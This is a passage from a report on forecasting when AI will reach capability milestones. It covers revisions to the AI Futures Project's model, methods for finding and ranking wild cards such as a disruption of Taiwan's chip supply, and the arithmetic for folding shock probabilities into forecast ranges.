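The AI Futures Project gives two reasons to expect acceleration. The first, which it also uses for its later model, is that the horizon must become infinite once AI outperforms people on tasks of every length. The second is that as tasks get longer, extending the horizon depends more on skills that carry over from one task to another. Going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes specialized knowledge, which differs from subject to subject, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks would mostly require AI to get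 better at planning and noticing mistakes.

The argument from infinity is sound, but it doesn't establish when growth would accelerate. The project concedes that growth could stay close to exponential until shortly before the end. Lifland estimated d by judging how much harder some doublings are than others, without looking at what the answers implied. Comparing the step from one hour to four hours with the step from one week to four weeks gave 0.93. Comparing the step from one week to four weeks with the step from one year to four years gave 0.7. The next model used 0.92, mainly because 0.7 fitted past data badly. METR found that changing d alone could move that model's forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

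titotal also showed that many different curves fit the past time horizons about equally well and lead to very different futures. The project agreed. METR had measured few systems, and a curve with three or more adjustable constants can pass close to all of them. Another of titotal's tests was to run the model backwards from 2025 and compare it with the record, a method called backcasting. The match was poor, and the cause turned out to be partly a programming error in how the model estimated AI's contribution to research. Correcting it moved the median date nine months later. With all the corrections that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had prompted, the median under Lifland's parameters went from August 2027 to November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

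### The revision of December 2025

The AI Futures Project then replaced the model, which delayed the forecast date of full coding automation by three to five years. With every parameter at Lifland's median, the old model forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027 if the doublings accelerated and in September 2028 if they did not. The new model forecast one in December 2031.

The project attributed about one year of the five-year difference from January 2027 to new parameter estimates, and another to slower projected growth in computing power and staff. Two years came from a smaller contribution by AI to research before coding is fully automated, partly because the old model had ignored that improvements become harder to find. The last year came from including the computing power that experiments need. Roughly three of the five years therefore came from changes to how the model works, and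 two from changes to its inputs.

By definition, the old model gave a 50% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before its median date, but the new model gave only a 9% chance of arrival before that same date. More sampling from the old model could not have revealed this shift, because every sample used equations in which research never ran short of computing power for experiments. The old model's interval covered uncertainty about the inputs, assuming the equations were right, but left out the larger uncertainty about the equations themselves.

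According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland's own median in April 2025 was 2030. Lifland had adjusted it by hand to be later than the model's median, to allow for possible errors or omissions in the model. This rough adjustment came closer to the new model's result than the old model did.

Several newspapers overstated the revision by comparing 2027, which had been the most likely single year, with the date the new model gives when every parameter is at its median. The most likely year usually comes before the median when the distribution has a long tail of late dates. With several uncertain inputs, the result at median parameters can also differ from the median of the simulations. Measuring a revision requires comparing the same statistic before and after.

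By April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, had moved his median for the automated coder back from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The December revision is therefore poor evidence that 2027 was too early. It does show that a careful group can move its median by several years without much new data, so an interval that doesn't allow for such a move is too narrow.

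Errors in a model's parameters can distort its forecast as much as errors in its equations. The AI Futures Project reports that correcting some key parameters in Davidson's 2023 model brings its median date for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. Sampling parameter values can at least cover errors of this kind, if the ranges are wide enough.

### Ways to widen a range for structural doubt

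One remedy is to average over models. The forecaster gives each model a weight, draws samples from each in proportion to its weight, and pools them. Suppose one model puts a milestone at the start of 2028 with a standard deviation of one year, and another puts it at the start of 2032 with a standard deviation of a year and a half. Their 80% intervals are 2.6 and 3.8 years long. If both forecasts follow bell curves and have equal weight, the pooled 80% interval is about six years long, from early 2027 to the spring of 2033.

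The variance of the pooled dates is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their means. Here that is 1.6 + 4 = 5.6, so the choice of model accounts for 71% of the variance. In effect, the choice of model is another parameter with its own Sobol index. The forecaster has to pool the distributions rather than average the dates, because averaging 2028 and 2032 gives 2030, which is unlikely under either model.

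Pooling models helps less when they resemble each other. Since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has weighted three methods of estimating the effective compute needed for an automated coder, based on time horizons, how much AI speeds up programmers, and AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo found that all three gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. But the methods share the rest of the model, and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for each, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

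Forecasters can avoid arguing about weights by reporting each model's result separately. The old AI Futures figures, for example, were January 2027 if the doublings accelerate and September 2028 if they don't. Readers can see that the shape of the curve changes the forecast by 20 months, and anyone who rejects the accelerating curve can use the later date. A pooled median would hide both the difference and the later date. But planners who need a single range have to weight the models themselves, probably with less knowledge than the forecaster.

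Forecasters can also start from a conclusion and search for the assumptions under which it fails. METR suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. In METR's own model, going from 37.5% automation in January 2026 to 99% in January 2036 requires effective compute to grow by an average of 4.3-fold a year if 1/v is 2.85, or 8.5-fold if 1/v is 4.2.

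That is well below the 13-fold growth METR assumed for early 2026, but more pessimistic estimates can fall short of it. If computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and efficiency grows 1.6-fold, the lowest published estimate, effective compute grows 4-fold and the conclusion narrowly fails. With the 2.8-fold efficiency gain that Ho and colleagues estimated, it grows 7-fold, which is enough unless automation is slow. If efficiency has been improving as slowly as the lowest estimate implies, the date could therefore slip past 2036 even if progress hits no hard limit.

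## How wild cards are identified

Random sampling and averaging over models cannot find an event that every model leaves out. If every model in a pool assumes that chip factories keep running, so does the pooled forecast. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* cites a review of 22 scenario studies, half of which considered a sudden or gradual break with the past. All but one of those relied on group discussion and qualitative information, while the studies without breaks used formal methods such as computer models. Most quantitative AI forecasts also use formal methods, so forecasters need to search separately for wild cards.

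Whether a search can find a wild card depends on how visible the event is beforehand. *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* distinguishes events in plain sight, which specialists expect but can't date, from events on the horizon, whose few early signs are hard to pick out from irrelevant ones. Covid-19 was in plain sight, because epidemiologists had warned of a pandemic for years. An example of an event on the horizon is the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1940 the future general Matthew Ridgway wrote a war game about a surprise attack on the American fleet there, but fellow officers refused to play it because they thought the attack too improbable. No method can detect events over the horizon.

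### Scanning for weak signals

*Wild cards, weak signals and organisational improvisation* (Mendonça, Cunha and colleagues, 2004) proposes a "wild card management system" in which an organisation watches for weak signals of the events it can anticipate and practises improvising for the rest. *The Strategic Strength of Weak Signal Analysis* (Mendonça, Caraça and Kaivo-oja, 2010) adds that such signals challenge people's usual picture of the world, which helps explain why people dismiss them.

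A scanner reads widely, including outside the field, and logs anything that conflicts with the forecast's assumptions. Each entry should list the event the signal might precede, the driver that event would affect, and a further observation that would rule out a harmless explanation. For example, the local votes against data centers in November 2026 could be an early sign of a general backlash against AI, or they could reflect annoyance about electricity bills. CFG defines a backlash as more than 70% of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely. Opinion polls on that question would help distinguish the two explanations, as would bills that restrict AI models instead of data centers.

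Wild cards are hard to identify mainly because there are so many signals to sort through. Before Pearl Harbor, for example, the few meaningful signals were scattered among thousands of others. People scanning for signals know better what to look for if they already have a list of candidate events.

### Going through the drivers

One way to list wild cards is to ask what could stop each driver, multiply it or make it matter less. CFG did something similar before writing its five scenarios. It started with 25 factors, defined precisely enough for others to check whether they had occurred. One was that more than a billion people use AI every week, and OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

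CFG then kept nine factors that were as independent of one another as possible. It left out disruption of Taiwan's chip supply and a global economic crisis because they act through other factors. Leaving them out makes sense for scenarios that combine every factor with every other, but it removes some of the most important wild cards.

The table applies the driver method to AI and takes many of its events from CFG's longer list. The delays are rough judgements. A blockade, for instance, would stop deliveries at once, but developers could keep training on the chips they already had.

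| Driver | Event | Effect on progress | Time to reach capability | Signal to watch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Blockade or invasion of Taiwan | Slower | 6 to 18 months | Buyers stockpiling chips |
| Chips | Supply shortages end early | Faster | 1 to 2 years | Shorter waits for memory |
| Power | National ban on new data centers | Slower | 1 to 3 years | State bills that copy local bans |
| Investment | Global recession | Slower | 1 to 2 years | Cancelled leases and chip orders |
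| Data | Generated data works for every subject | Faster | Under a year | Gains on tasks no computer can check |
| Algorithms | Far cheaper training method | Faster | Under a year | Small laboratory matches the leaders |
| Algorithms | Theft of a leader's methods | Faster for rivals | Under a year | One rival suddenly catches up |
| AI research | Jump to superintelligence in a month | Faster | Weeks | Research speeding up every month |
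| Rules | Treaty limiting large models | Slower | Under a year | US–China talks on inspections |
| Rules | Developer pauses at a safety threshold | Slower | Months | Unexplained gaps between releases |

The direction of an effect can depend on what the forecast measures. Theft would leave the world's best system unchanged but could greatly improve the second-best. A single event can also have opposing effects. CFG expects that a disruption in Taiwan could slow the growth of computing power and cause a global economic crisis, but also make an AI arms race between the United States and China more likely, which could bring in government money. The table shows only the most direct effect.

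### Writing the history of a failed forecast

The driver method starts with causes, but Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, suggest starting with outcomes. Planners estimate the best and worst outcomes they think possible, make both more extreme, and ask what could cause them. They extend the range again each time they find a believable explanation. When they can't find one, they stop and write down why they consider the outcome implausible.

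A group examining the forecast that AI will reach a one-month horizon between May 2028 and January 2031 could begin with the statement "It is February 2031, and no system has reached a one-month horizon." Each member writes a short history of how that happened. The group then repeats the exercise with the date moved to 2033 and later to 2040, and again for a system that reaches the horizon in early 2028.

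The past tense is deliberate. In a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, which Wright and Goodwin cite, people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined that it had already happened. This partly offsets the known tendency of people working backwards to overlook causes missing from the diagram in front of them.

The wording of the instructions also affects how extreme people's answers are. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues asked people for high and low values of outcomes such as British deaths from further waves of coronavirus. Some were asked for values that were extreme but still "probable", others for "plausible" or "surprising" values. The "probable" and "plausible" values did not differ significantly, but the "surprising" ones were more extreme. The official AI scenarios described earlier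 all aim to be plausible, so they may cover a narrower range than intended. The experiment doesn't show that wider ranges are more accurate, but in a search for possible wild cards, leaving one out is a worse mistake than including one too many.

### Asking experts before they confer

People who discuss a question before answering it tend to drop ideas that the rest of the group finds odd. An organiser using the Delphi method therefore surveys experts individually, sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, and lets them revise their own over several rounds. Qi and Tapio combined this method with scanning in a study of online retail in China, and their panel assessed 27 possible wild cards.

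Hauptman, Hoppe and Raban used publications, interviews and brainstorming to collect wild cards for European transport, then surveyed experts about 14 of them. The experts rated how likely each event was in different periods, how it would affect each part of the industry and how soon those effects would appear. They also suggested early warning signs. The work took a lot of the experts' time and nobody repeated it, so the results would become outdated.

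Delphi surveys usually aim for consensus, which is the wrong goal in a search for wild cards. An event named by only one expert in thirty should stay on the list until someone finds a good reason to remove it. Further discussion may not bring agreement anyway. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, cites a tournament in which specialists and forecasters with strong track records debated the risks of AI for months without their estimates converging. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Goodwin and Wright think that exchanging reasons can in principle make up for scarce data, but they warn that a whole panel may believe the same false theory.

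### Searching past cases

Forecasters can't look up how often a blockade has halted AI chip production. Goodwin and Wright point out that broader categories contain more cases, so a forecaster should look for past breaks in trend with the same structure. A blockade of Taiwan would be a politically motivated interruption of an input that has few suppliers and takes years to replace. The 1973 oil shock fits that description fairly well. The fall in the cost of DNA sequencing is a better comparison for a far cheaper training method.

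Such comparisons can suggest what to look for, but they come only from the past, which may not include the rarest events. Ordinary variation is an even poorer guide. On Black Monday in 1987, share prices fell by 20 standard deviations. If price changes followed a bell curve, as many financial models assume, a fall of that size would not be expected even once in the lifetime of the universe. A forecaster who has only seen smooth growth in computing power could similarly underestimate the chance of a sudden change.

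### Sorting and ranking the candidates

Some candidate wild cards are trends that people have overlooked. In a 2006 article in the Journal of Futures Studies, *Was It a Wild Card or Just Our Blindness to Gradual Change?*, Elina Hiltunen distinguished wild cards from gradual changes by how quickly they happen. Many published examples of wild cards were gradual changes.

The same test works for AI. One of CFG's factors is AI that makes the whole AI research process at least three times as fast. A forecaster relying on steady trends might have called this a wild card in early 2025. By autumn 2026, METR had measured faster progress at Anthropic, and several forecasting models already included AI's contribution to research. A gradual speed-up therefore belongs in the main forecast, and only a sudden one is in the table.

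Another way to sort events is by who believes they are likely. In 2011 the futurist Oliver Markley proposed four types, which Andy Hines summarises on the blog Andy Hinesight. Type I is the classic wild card, which people accept as possible but unlikely. Experts consider the other three types likely. Non-experts don't believe in Type II events, disagree about Type III and accept Type IV. Hines thinks climate change began as Type I, became Type II as scientists grew convinced, and reached Type III when the public began to argue about it.

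According to Hines, Markley's reasons for disbelief include propaganda, censorship, taboo and the poor reputation of the person giving the warning. Types II to IV should not count as wild cards in a forecast, because an event that experts expect should already be in the central range. But forecasters can use the distinction to see which parts of the range they will have to defend to their readers. It is less helpful where experts disagree, as they do about a sudden jump to superintelligence.

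Petersen's *Wild Cards* gives two criteria besides scope and speed for ranking the remaining events. An event ranks higher if it can set off others, or if it could strike when institutions are already under strain. Petersen's example is a great earthquake on the American West Coast followed closely by a terrorist nuclear explosion. The two would do more harm together than apart. For AI, a recession would matter more in late 2026 than a few years earlier, because developers now depend more on lenders. A forecaster of AI capability should rank events by how much they would change the forecast, since a disaster that kills many people may barely affect it.

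### Objections to lists of wild cards

Little evidence shows which of these methods works best. Bruno Silva's 2013 dissertation, also called *Wild Cards*, found 71 relevant articles, 65% of them theoretical.

Critics say that wild-card lists mostly show what their compilers already fear. Wright and Goodwin accept this, and report that people in scenario workshops tend to choose economic variables and whatever is in the news. Petersen's list from around 2000 includes nanotechnology and contact with aliens, while a 2026 list in The Strategist includes quantum computers that break encryption and a chain reaction of colliding space debris. Each reflects the concerns of its time, although Petersen's also includes a global epidemic. The usual remedy is to invite outsiders with contrary views and to ask what the group has left out and why. Wright and Goodwin concede that nobody has properly evaluated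 what such outsiders contribute.

People also tend to overlook dull events in favor of vivid ones, because they judge an event likelier when examples come easily to mind. A detailed story makes this worse, since each step seems to lead naturally to the next. The driver method helps because it requires an entry for power equipment as well as for war. A doubling of the delivery time for electrical transformers could delay more data centers than a terrorist attack. Wright and Goodwin also cite research on crisis management that recommends preparing for crises that need different responses, even if some seem unlikely. By that standard, five kinds of military conflict that all stop chip deliveries count as one entry.

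The hardest objection to answer is that no list of wild cards can contain black swans. Risk analysts sometimes add a category called "other", but Derbyshire and colleagues note that this doesn't make the events in it any less surprising. They would rather move as many events as possible out of that category. For the events that remain, *Wild Cards in Natural Resource Planning* recommends general resilience, which includes keeping a diversity of options and building systems whose parts can keep working when others fail. Hauptman and Steinmüller, in *Surprising Scenarios*, defend inventing events because working out their consequences can be instructive even if the events never happen.

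A forecaster can also test how large a break could be without naming its cause. Ilmola and Rovenskaya did this by subjecting a simulated economy to extreme shocks, one of which collapsed whole regional economies. The results still depend on the rules of the model.

The forecast range for the one-month horizon runs from May 2028 to January 2031, with a central date of January 2029. Progress would have to stop for more than two years to push the central date past January 2031. A single 2.5-fold jump in the horizon would be enough to bring it forward to before May 2028. At the ratio that Whitfill and colleagues use, that takes about an eightfold jump in effective compute. If progress is already at the slow end of the range, any pause will push the date past January 2031.

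## How the probability and effect of a wild card are estimated

For each wild card, a forecaster needs to estimate the chance that it happens within the forecast period and how far it would move the forecast if it did. Both estimates are usually rough, but the arithmetic for combining them is exact and shows which wild cards matter.

### From an annual chance to a ten-year one

The first number usually starts as a hazard rate, the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the event happens within t years is

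1 − (1 − h)^t

If a wild card has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens within ten years is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Adding the yearly chances gives 20%, which is close enough. At 10% a year, adding them gives 100%, but the correct figure is 65%.

The formula can also convert a cumulative probability into an annual one. In July 2021, six forecasters with strong track records gave a median 14% chance of a conflict between China and Taiwan killing at least 100 people within five years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) calculate in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* that this implies about 3% a year, and therefore 26% over ten years and 36% over fifteen. They assume that the risk stays constant, which other forecasts in their collection contradict. In May 2023, Metaculus users gave a 5% chance of a Chinese invasion by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Those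 figures imply a hazard rate of almost 6% a year in the late 2020s and just over 3% in the early 2030s. Spreading the 40% evenly over the whole period would therefore underestimate the risk to a milestone due in 2029.

### Where the rates come from

The simplest way to estimate a wild card's probability is to use a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat the Great Depression as the only slump in about 200 years of American history that slowed technology. That gives 0.5% a year, or about 10% over twenty years. The standard error of a rate is roughly the rate divided by the square root of the number of events, so with one event the error is as large as the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for one depression in 200 years runs from 0.01% to 2.8% a year, which puts the twenty-year chance anywhere from less than 1% to more than 40%.

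Even a record with no events limits how high the probability is likely to be. China and Taiwan had gone 44 years without open war when the paper appeared. With a hazard rate of 6.6% a year, a period that long without war would occur about one time in twenty, so the record is evidence against higher rates but provides little evidence about lower ones.

Expert panels can allow for changes that a historical count misses, but the resulting probability depends on how their answers are interpreted. In a March 2022 poll of international relations experts, 7% expected China to use force against Taiwan within a year and 71% did not, with a median confidence of 7 out of 10. If that confidence means a 70% chance of peace, the chance of an attack is 30% a year, which the paper rejects as "irresponsibly high". If the probability is instead the share of experts who expected an attack, three years of polls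 average 8% a year, or 34% over five years, more than double the 14% from the six forecasters.

Prediction markets reward accurate forecasts. A trader who buys a contract at 5 cents receives $1 if the event happens, but a sceptic has to put up 95 cents to win 5. For every dollar a manipulator spends pushing the price up, someone else must risk $19 to push it back. Betting against a one-year contract at 4 cents earns at most 4.2%, so when deposits pay 5%, even someone certain that the event won't happen has no financial reason to correct the price. Market prices of a few cents are therefore weak evidence of whether a wild card has a 1% or a 4% chance.

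Checking any of these sources against results takes a very long time. Suppose a panel gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events whose true chance is 3%. The chance that at most one of them happens is still about one in five, and the panel would then look well calibrated. A forecaster does better to run the calculation with a low rate and a high one, perhaps 1% and 5% a year, to see whether the answer changes enough to matter.

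### Adding a shock to a forecast

A shock enters a forecast as a mixture, which is the average of the forecast with the shock and the forecast without it, weighted by the chance of each:

P = (1 − p) × P(without) + p × P(with)

If a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by some date without the shock and a 20% chance with it, and the shock itself has a 10% chance of happening, the overall chance is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 20% = 47%, so including a fairly serious shock lowers the forecast by three percentage points.

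The ends of a range can move much further. In the running example, AI reaches a one-month time horizon between May 2028 and January 2031. If the logarithm of the doubling time follows a bell curve, the median is April 2029. The table adds a 10% chance that something halts progress before AI reaches that horizon.

| | No shock | 10% chance of a three-year halt | 10% chance of a permanent halt |
|---|---|---|---|
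| 10th percentile | May 2028 | May 2028 | May 2028 |
| Median | April 2029 | June 2029 | June 2029 |
| 90th percentile | January 2031 | December 2031 | Never |

The three-year halt delays the median by less than two months and the 90th percentile by eleven months. Near the median, each extra month adds 3.4 percentage points to the chance that the milestone has arrived, so a short delay makes up for the probability lost to the shock. By January 2031, the shock has lowered the chance of arrival from 90% to 81%, and each extra month adds only 0.9 points, so making up the nine-point loss takes most of a year.

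A favourable shock similarly moves mainly the early end of the forecast range. If there is a 10% chance that a breakthrough brings the milestone forward to 2027, the 10th percentile moves from May 2028 to November 2027, while the median and the 90th percentile each move by less than two months. Forecasters can therefore ignore most wild cards only if they report a median without an 80% interval.

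The table uses the same chance of a shock however long the milestone takes, but slower progress leaves more time for a shock to occur. At 2% a year, the chance of a shock is under 3% if the milestone takes 16 months and almost 8% if it takes four years. A simulation can account for this by drawing at random, for every simulated year, whether the event happens and how long a delay it causes. This adds shocks mainly to the runs that were already late, which extends the late end of the range further.

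The size of the delay is often harder to estimate than the hazard rate. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report that US patent applications fell by more than 40% in the Depression and did not regain their earlier peak until the 1960s, yet people invented a great deal in the 1930s. They assume that half of all depressions would push their milestone past its deadline, but someone who looked only at the inventions could defend a much smaller share.

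### Ten steps multiplied together

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" is the best-known attempt to quantify wild cards in an AI forecast. Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote it for an Open Philanthropy contest that asked about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They divided the development of such AI into ten steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

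| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for such AI | 60% | 85% |
| AI that learns faster than people | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Enough chips and power | 46% | 99% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 95% |
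| No derailment by depression | 95% | 98% |
| **All steps** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Each of the last five figures accounts for the chance that the event happens without delaying the milestone past the deadline. The 30% figure for war is a 40% chance of severe conflict multiplied by a 75% chance that such a conflict would cause that delay. The figure for depression is half the 10% base rate. The figure for delay caused by AI includes the possibility that an advanced but expensive system warns people to slow down.

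The chance of avoiding all five wild-card derailments is 38%. They reduce the forecast by a factor of 2.7, whereas the five technical steps reduce it by a factor of 94. Without the derailments, the forecast would still be only about 1%.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* criticizes this kind of result. A writer can make almost any outcome look unlikely by listing many stages, giving each a probability and multiplying them. The standard example is a 2015 article in which Nate Silver, the election forecaster, listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance at each. The product is about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. On Silver's figures, a candidate who had passed four stages would still have only a 25% chance of passing the other two, although passing four is strong evidence that the candidate is better than people thought.

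Multiplying the chances of passing each stage can greatly understate the chance of passing them all. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or weak, with a 10% chance. If we don't know which it is, each stage has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the six figures gives about 1.6%. The actual chance of passing all six is about 27% (half of 0.9^6, since a weak candidate almost never passes them all), which is 17 times higher.

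People also tend to avoid probabilities near 100%. Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps gives 11% if each is 80% and 60% if each is 95%, and few forecasters can tell an 80% step from a 95% one. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises against using this method at all. Jeff Kaufman, one of the people the post criticizes, replied that his probabilities were already conditional. His *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's list of errors, in which the first is failing to use conditional probabilities.

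Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the objection and gave the same reply. They raised their probabilities for war and regulation because they were imagining a world close to very capable AI, and they assumed that such a world would build chip factories far faster than today's. They argue that their steps are general enough to cover many technical routes. They also cite the 41% estimate for 2100 as proof that ten steps can produce a high number when the deadline is far away.

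The multiplication is valid if every figure is conditional, and the 2100 test shows that the structure doesn't always produce a tiny probability. The weakness is in the figures. Most of the war risk comes from Taiwan's dominance of chip production, but an earlier step assumes that the world massively expands that production, probably in many places. The framework also includes five kinds of shock that could derail progress but none that could advance it. If three favourable surprises, such as a race between governments, each had a 1% chance of delivering the milestone by 2043, the total would rise from 0.4% to 3.3%.

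The derailment figures also do not apply to the shorter forecasts common in 2026. A 40% chance of severe war over twenty years corresponds to about 12% over five. If three in four such wars would still cause derailment, the derailment risk falls from 30% to 9%. The paper advises readers who expect the milestone within five or ten years to reduce these figures substantially.

Giving a single probability for each step also hides how uncertain their product is. This is the main argument of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a similar contest about AI catastrophes. Suppose three steps must all happen, and each is independently equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%. The average product is 12.5%, but the true figure is about 8% or less in seven cases out of eight and about 73% in the other. A planner would gain more from finding out which case applies than from refining the average.

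### Writing the story and pricing it

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one group write detailed accounts of catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and how costly each one is. The proposal is based on an exercise that the US government already runs for terrorism insurance. The government asked insurers to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical claims if a car bomb containing radioactive caesium and 100 pounds of TNT exploded at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind from the southwest.

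In the proposed version, an agency writes one such account about AI and sends it to underwriters, who estimate the event's frequency and average loss. The agency combines these figures with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the result and starts on the next account. Each round adds estimates for an event that nobody had thought of before.

The mathematics is a jump process, a standard tool in insurance. A quantity follows a steady trend with small random fluctuations, and from time to time a sudden loss knocks it down:

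X(t) = αt + σW(t) − (all jumps up to time t)

Here α is the trend, σW(t) is the random fluctuation, and the jumps arrive at an average rate λ with an average size ξ. The underwriters supply λ and ξ, and the expected loss from jumps is λ × ξ a year. Carpenter and colleagues use the process for harm that AI causes, but it can model interruptions to AI progress equally well. Suppose the time horizon doubles twice a year, and shocks arrive at an average rate of 0.02 a year and each removes four doublings. Over ten years the trend gives 20 doublings. The expected loss is only 0.8 of a doubling, but its standard deviation is 1.8, so the shocks again affect the spread more than the average.

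Keeping the story writers and the underwriters apart helps because people who have spent weeks on a story tend to find it believable, and underwriters who had no part in it are freer to say that it will almost never happen. The stories also give the underwriters something definite to price. An insurer can work out the cost of a bomb of known size at a known corner, but "a terrorist attack" could cost almost anything.

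As with the British "Slow Burn" scenario, though, so much detail makes the exact event almost impossible, so a forecaster needs the rate for all similar attacks. The Atlanta exercise avoids this problem because it covers losses but not probability, which makes it a precedent for only half of the proposal. The formal argument that speculation improves risk estimates also depends on underwriters' errors averaging out. Carpenter and colleagues find that if underwriters are too anxious, the process could lead a regulator to block a technology without good reason. Nothing corrects such errors quickly, because an imagined event produces no claims to compare with the estimate.

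### Shocks that arrive together

The simple jump process treats each shock as independent of the last. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that real shocks cluster, since a newly discovered weakness can lead to a series of attacks, and damage to a power grid can spread to financial markets. In AI, a single war could cut off chip supplies, deter lenders and end cooperation between researchers at the same time.

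When wild cards are correlated, the chance of no delay is higher, but any delay that occurs is likely to be much longer. Suppose a chip shortage, a financial crisis and a breakdown in cooperation each have a 10% chance of delaying AI progress by a year. The average total delay is 0.3 years whether or not the three are connected. If they are independent, the chance of no delay is 73% and the chance of a three-year delay is 0.1%. If they can only occur together, as the result of one war, those chances are 90% and 10%.

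Correlation between derailments also changes the ten-step estimate. If the five derailments are independent, there is a 38% chance that none occurs. If the other four happened only in worlds that also had a derailing war, that chance would be 70%, and the joint probability would almost double to 0.7%. The true chance is somewhere between 38% and 70%. Conditional estimates should already reflect the correlation, but people find it hard to estimate the risk of a depression in a world they have just assumed to be peaceful.

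The total delay may not equal the sum of the separate delays. A company that cannot buy chips is delayed little further by losing its loans, but once chips are available again, it has no money to buy them. A simulation can represent this by first drawing whether a war occurs, then drawing whether a financial crisis and an embargo occur and how long each lasts, with probabilities that depend on the war.

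Progress and shocks can also influence each other. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that a country about to build AI that replaces most workers gives its rivals a reason to attack. If they are right, simulated runs with fast AI progress need a higher annual hazard rate, which partly offsets their shorter exposure to shocks.

### What "assuming no major disruption" leaves out

Many forecasters omit shocks from their models, which is reasonable if they say so. The AI Futures Project warns that its model "doesn't take into account everything". *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters should go further, stating when they exclude outside shocks and estimating how likely those shocks are. It also complains that even the project's all-things-considered forecasts do not mention a conflict. Those forecasts have long tails of late dates, but a reader can't tell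 how much of each tail allows for war.

Leaving wild cards out of a range makes it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% interval that assumes no disruption, there is a 15% chance of one, and any disruption would push the result outside the interval. The interval then has a 0.85 × 0.8 = 68% chance of containing the outcome. Even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated for cases without disruption, the outcome will fall outside the interval more often than a planner who relies on the 80% expects.

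"Major" also needs a definition that someone can check later, such as a fall of more than half in worldwide AI chip shipments for two quarters in a row. It should be clear whether the condition excludes favourable shocks as well as harmful ones.

A forecaster who corrects for shocks can also count them twice. A Metaculus question about when a milestone will arrive has no exemption for wars, so its users should already have allowed for them, and the forecaster should not subtract that risk again. METR's time-horizon data begin in 2019 and so cover a pandemic and a worldwide chip shortage. A forecaster who extends that trend has already included disruptions of that size.

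It is most useful to report the forecast without the shock, the forecast with it, and the chance of the shock as three separate numbers. In the first example these were 50%, 20% and 10%, which combine to give a forecast of 47%. A reader who thinks the shock is three times as likely can then replace 47% with 41% without rebuilding the model.

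## Events that could hold AI progress below the forecast range

In the running example, AI reaches a one-month time horizon between May 2028 and January 2031. The loss of Taiwan's chip production, a collapse in funding or a deliberate decision to slow down could delay this past the end of the range. Forecasters have some recent evidence on the last two. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and in June the US government forced a company to withdraw its best models.

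### The loss of Taiwan's chip production

Taiwan makes more than 90% of the world's advanced chips and more than 90% of its AI servers, according to Business Sweden's *Taiwan's Leadership in the Global AI Supply Chain Stays Firm*. The server figure probably includes servers that Taiwanese companies such as Foxconn and Quanta assemble abroad. The chip figure matters more because a company can move an assembly line much faster than it can build a chip factory.

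TSMC has been adding capacity in Arizona. A former US Commerce Department official quoted in AmCham Taiwan's *How Long Can Taiwan Ride the AI Wave?* (2026) expects a growing share of production to go there but the "crown jewels" to stay in Taiwan. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, four and a half years later, in peacetime and with its engineers in Taiwan available to help. If war destroyed the Taiwanese factories, replacing most of their output would probably take three to five years, even if governments sped up the work. If a blockade left the factories intact, they could restart within months of its end. A two-year stop is therefore a middle case.

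If chip deliveries from Taiwan stopped, existing data centers would keep running, because installed chips need electricity and cooling but no further supplies from their manufacturer. If 5% of chips failed each year, about 90% would still work after two years. Chips that had already left Taiwan would also keep arriving for some months. Developers would lose the growth in computing capacity they had planned for, and the effect would show in new models perhaps 6 to 18 months after deliveries stopped.

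If the world's AI computing capacity would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold a year, a two-year stop in deliveries would leave it at about a sixth of the level it would have reached (2.5 × 2.5 is about six). Factories elsewhere would make little difference at first. If each year they supplied a tenth of the volume delivered in the year before the stop, capacity would grow by only 12% in two years. Once deliveries resumed and capacity grew at its old rate, it would remain two years behind its former path.

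The largest developers could reduce the impact by outbidding everyone else for existing chips, but this would give them at most the equivalent of about nine months of normal growth. The five largest already had just under half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, so acquiring the rest would only about double their capacity.

### How much algorithmic progress would continue

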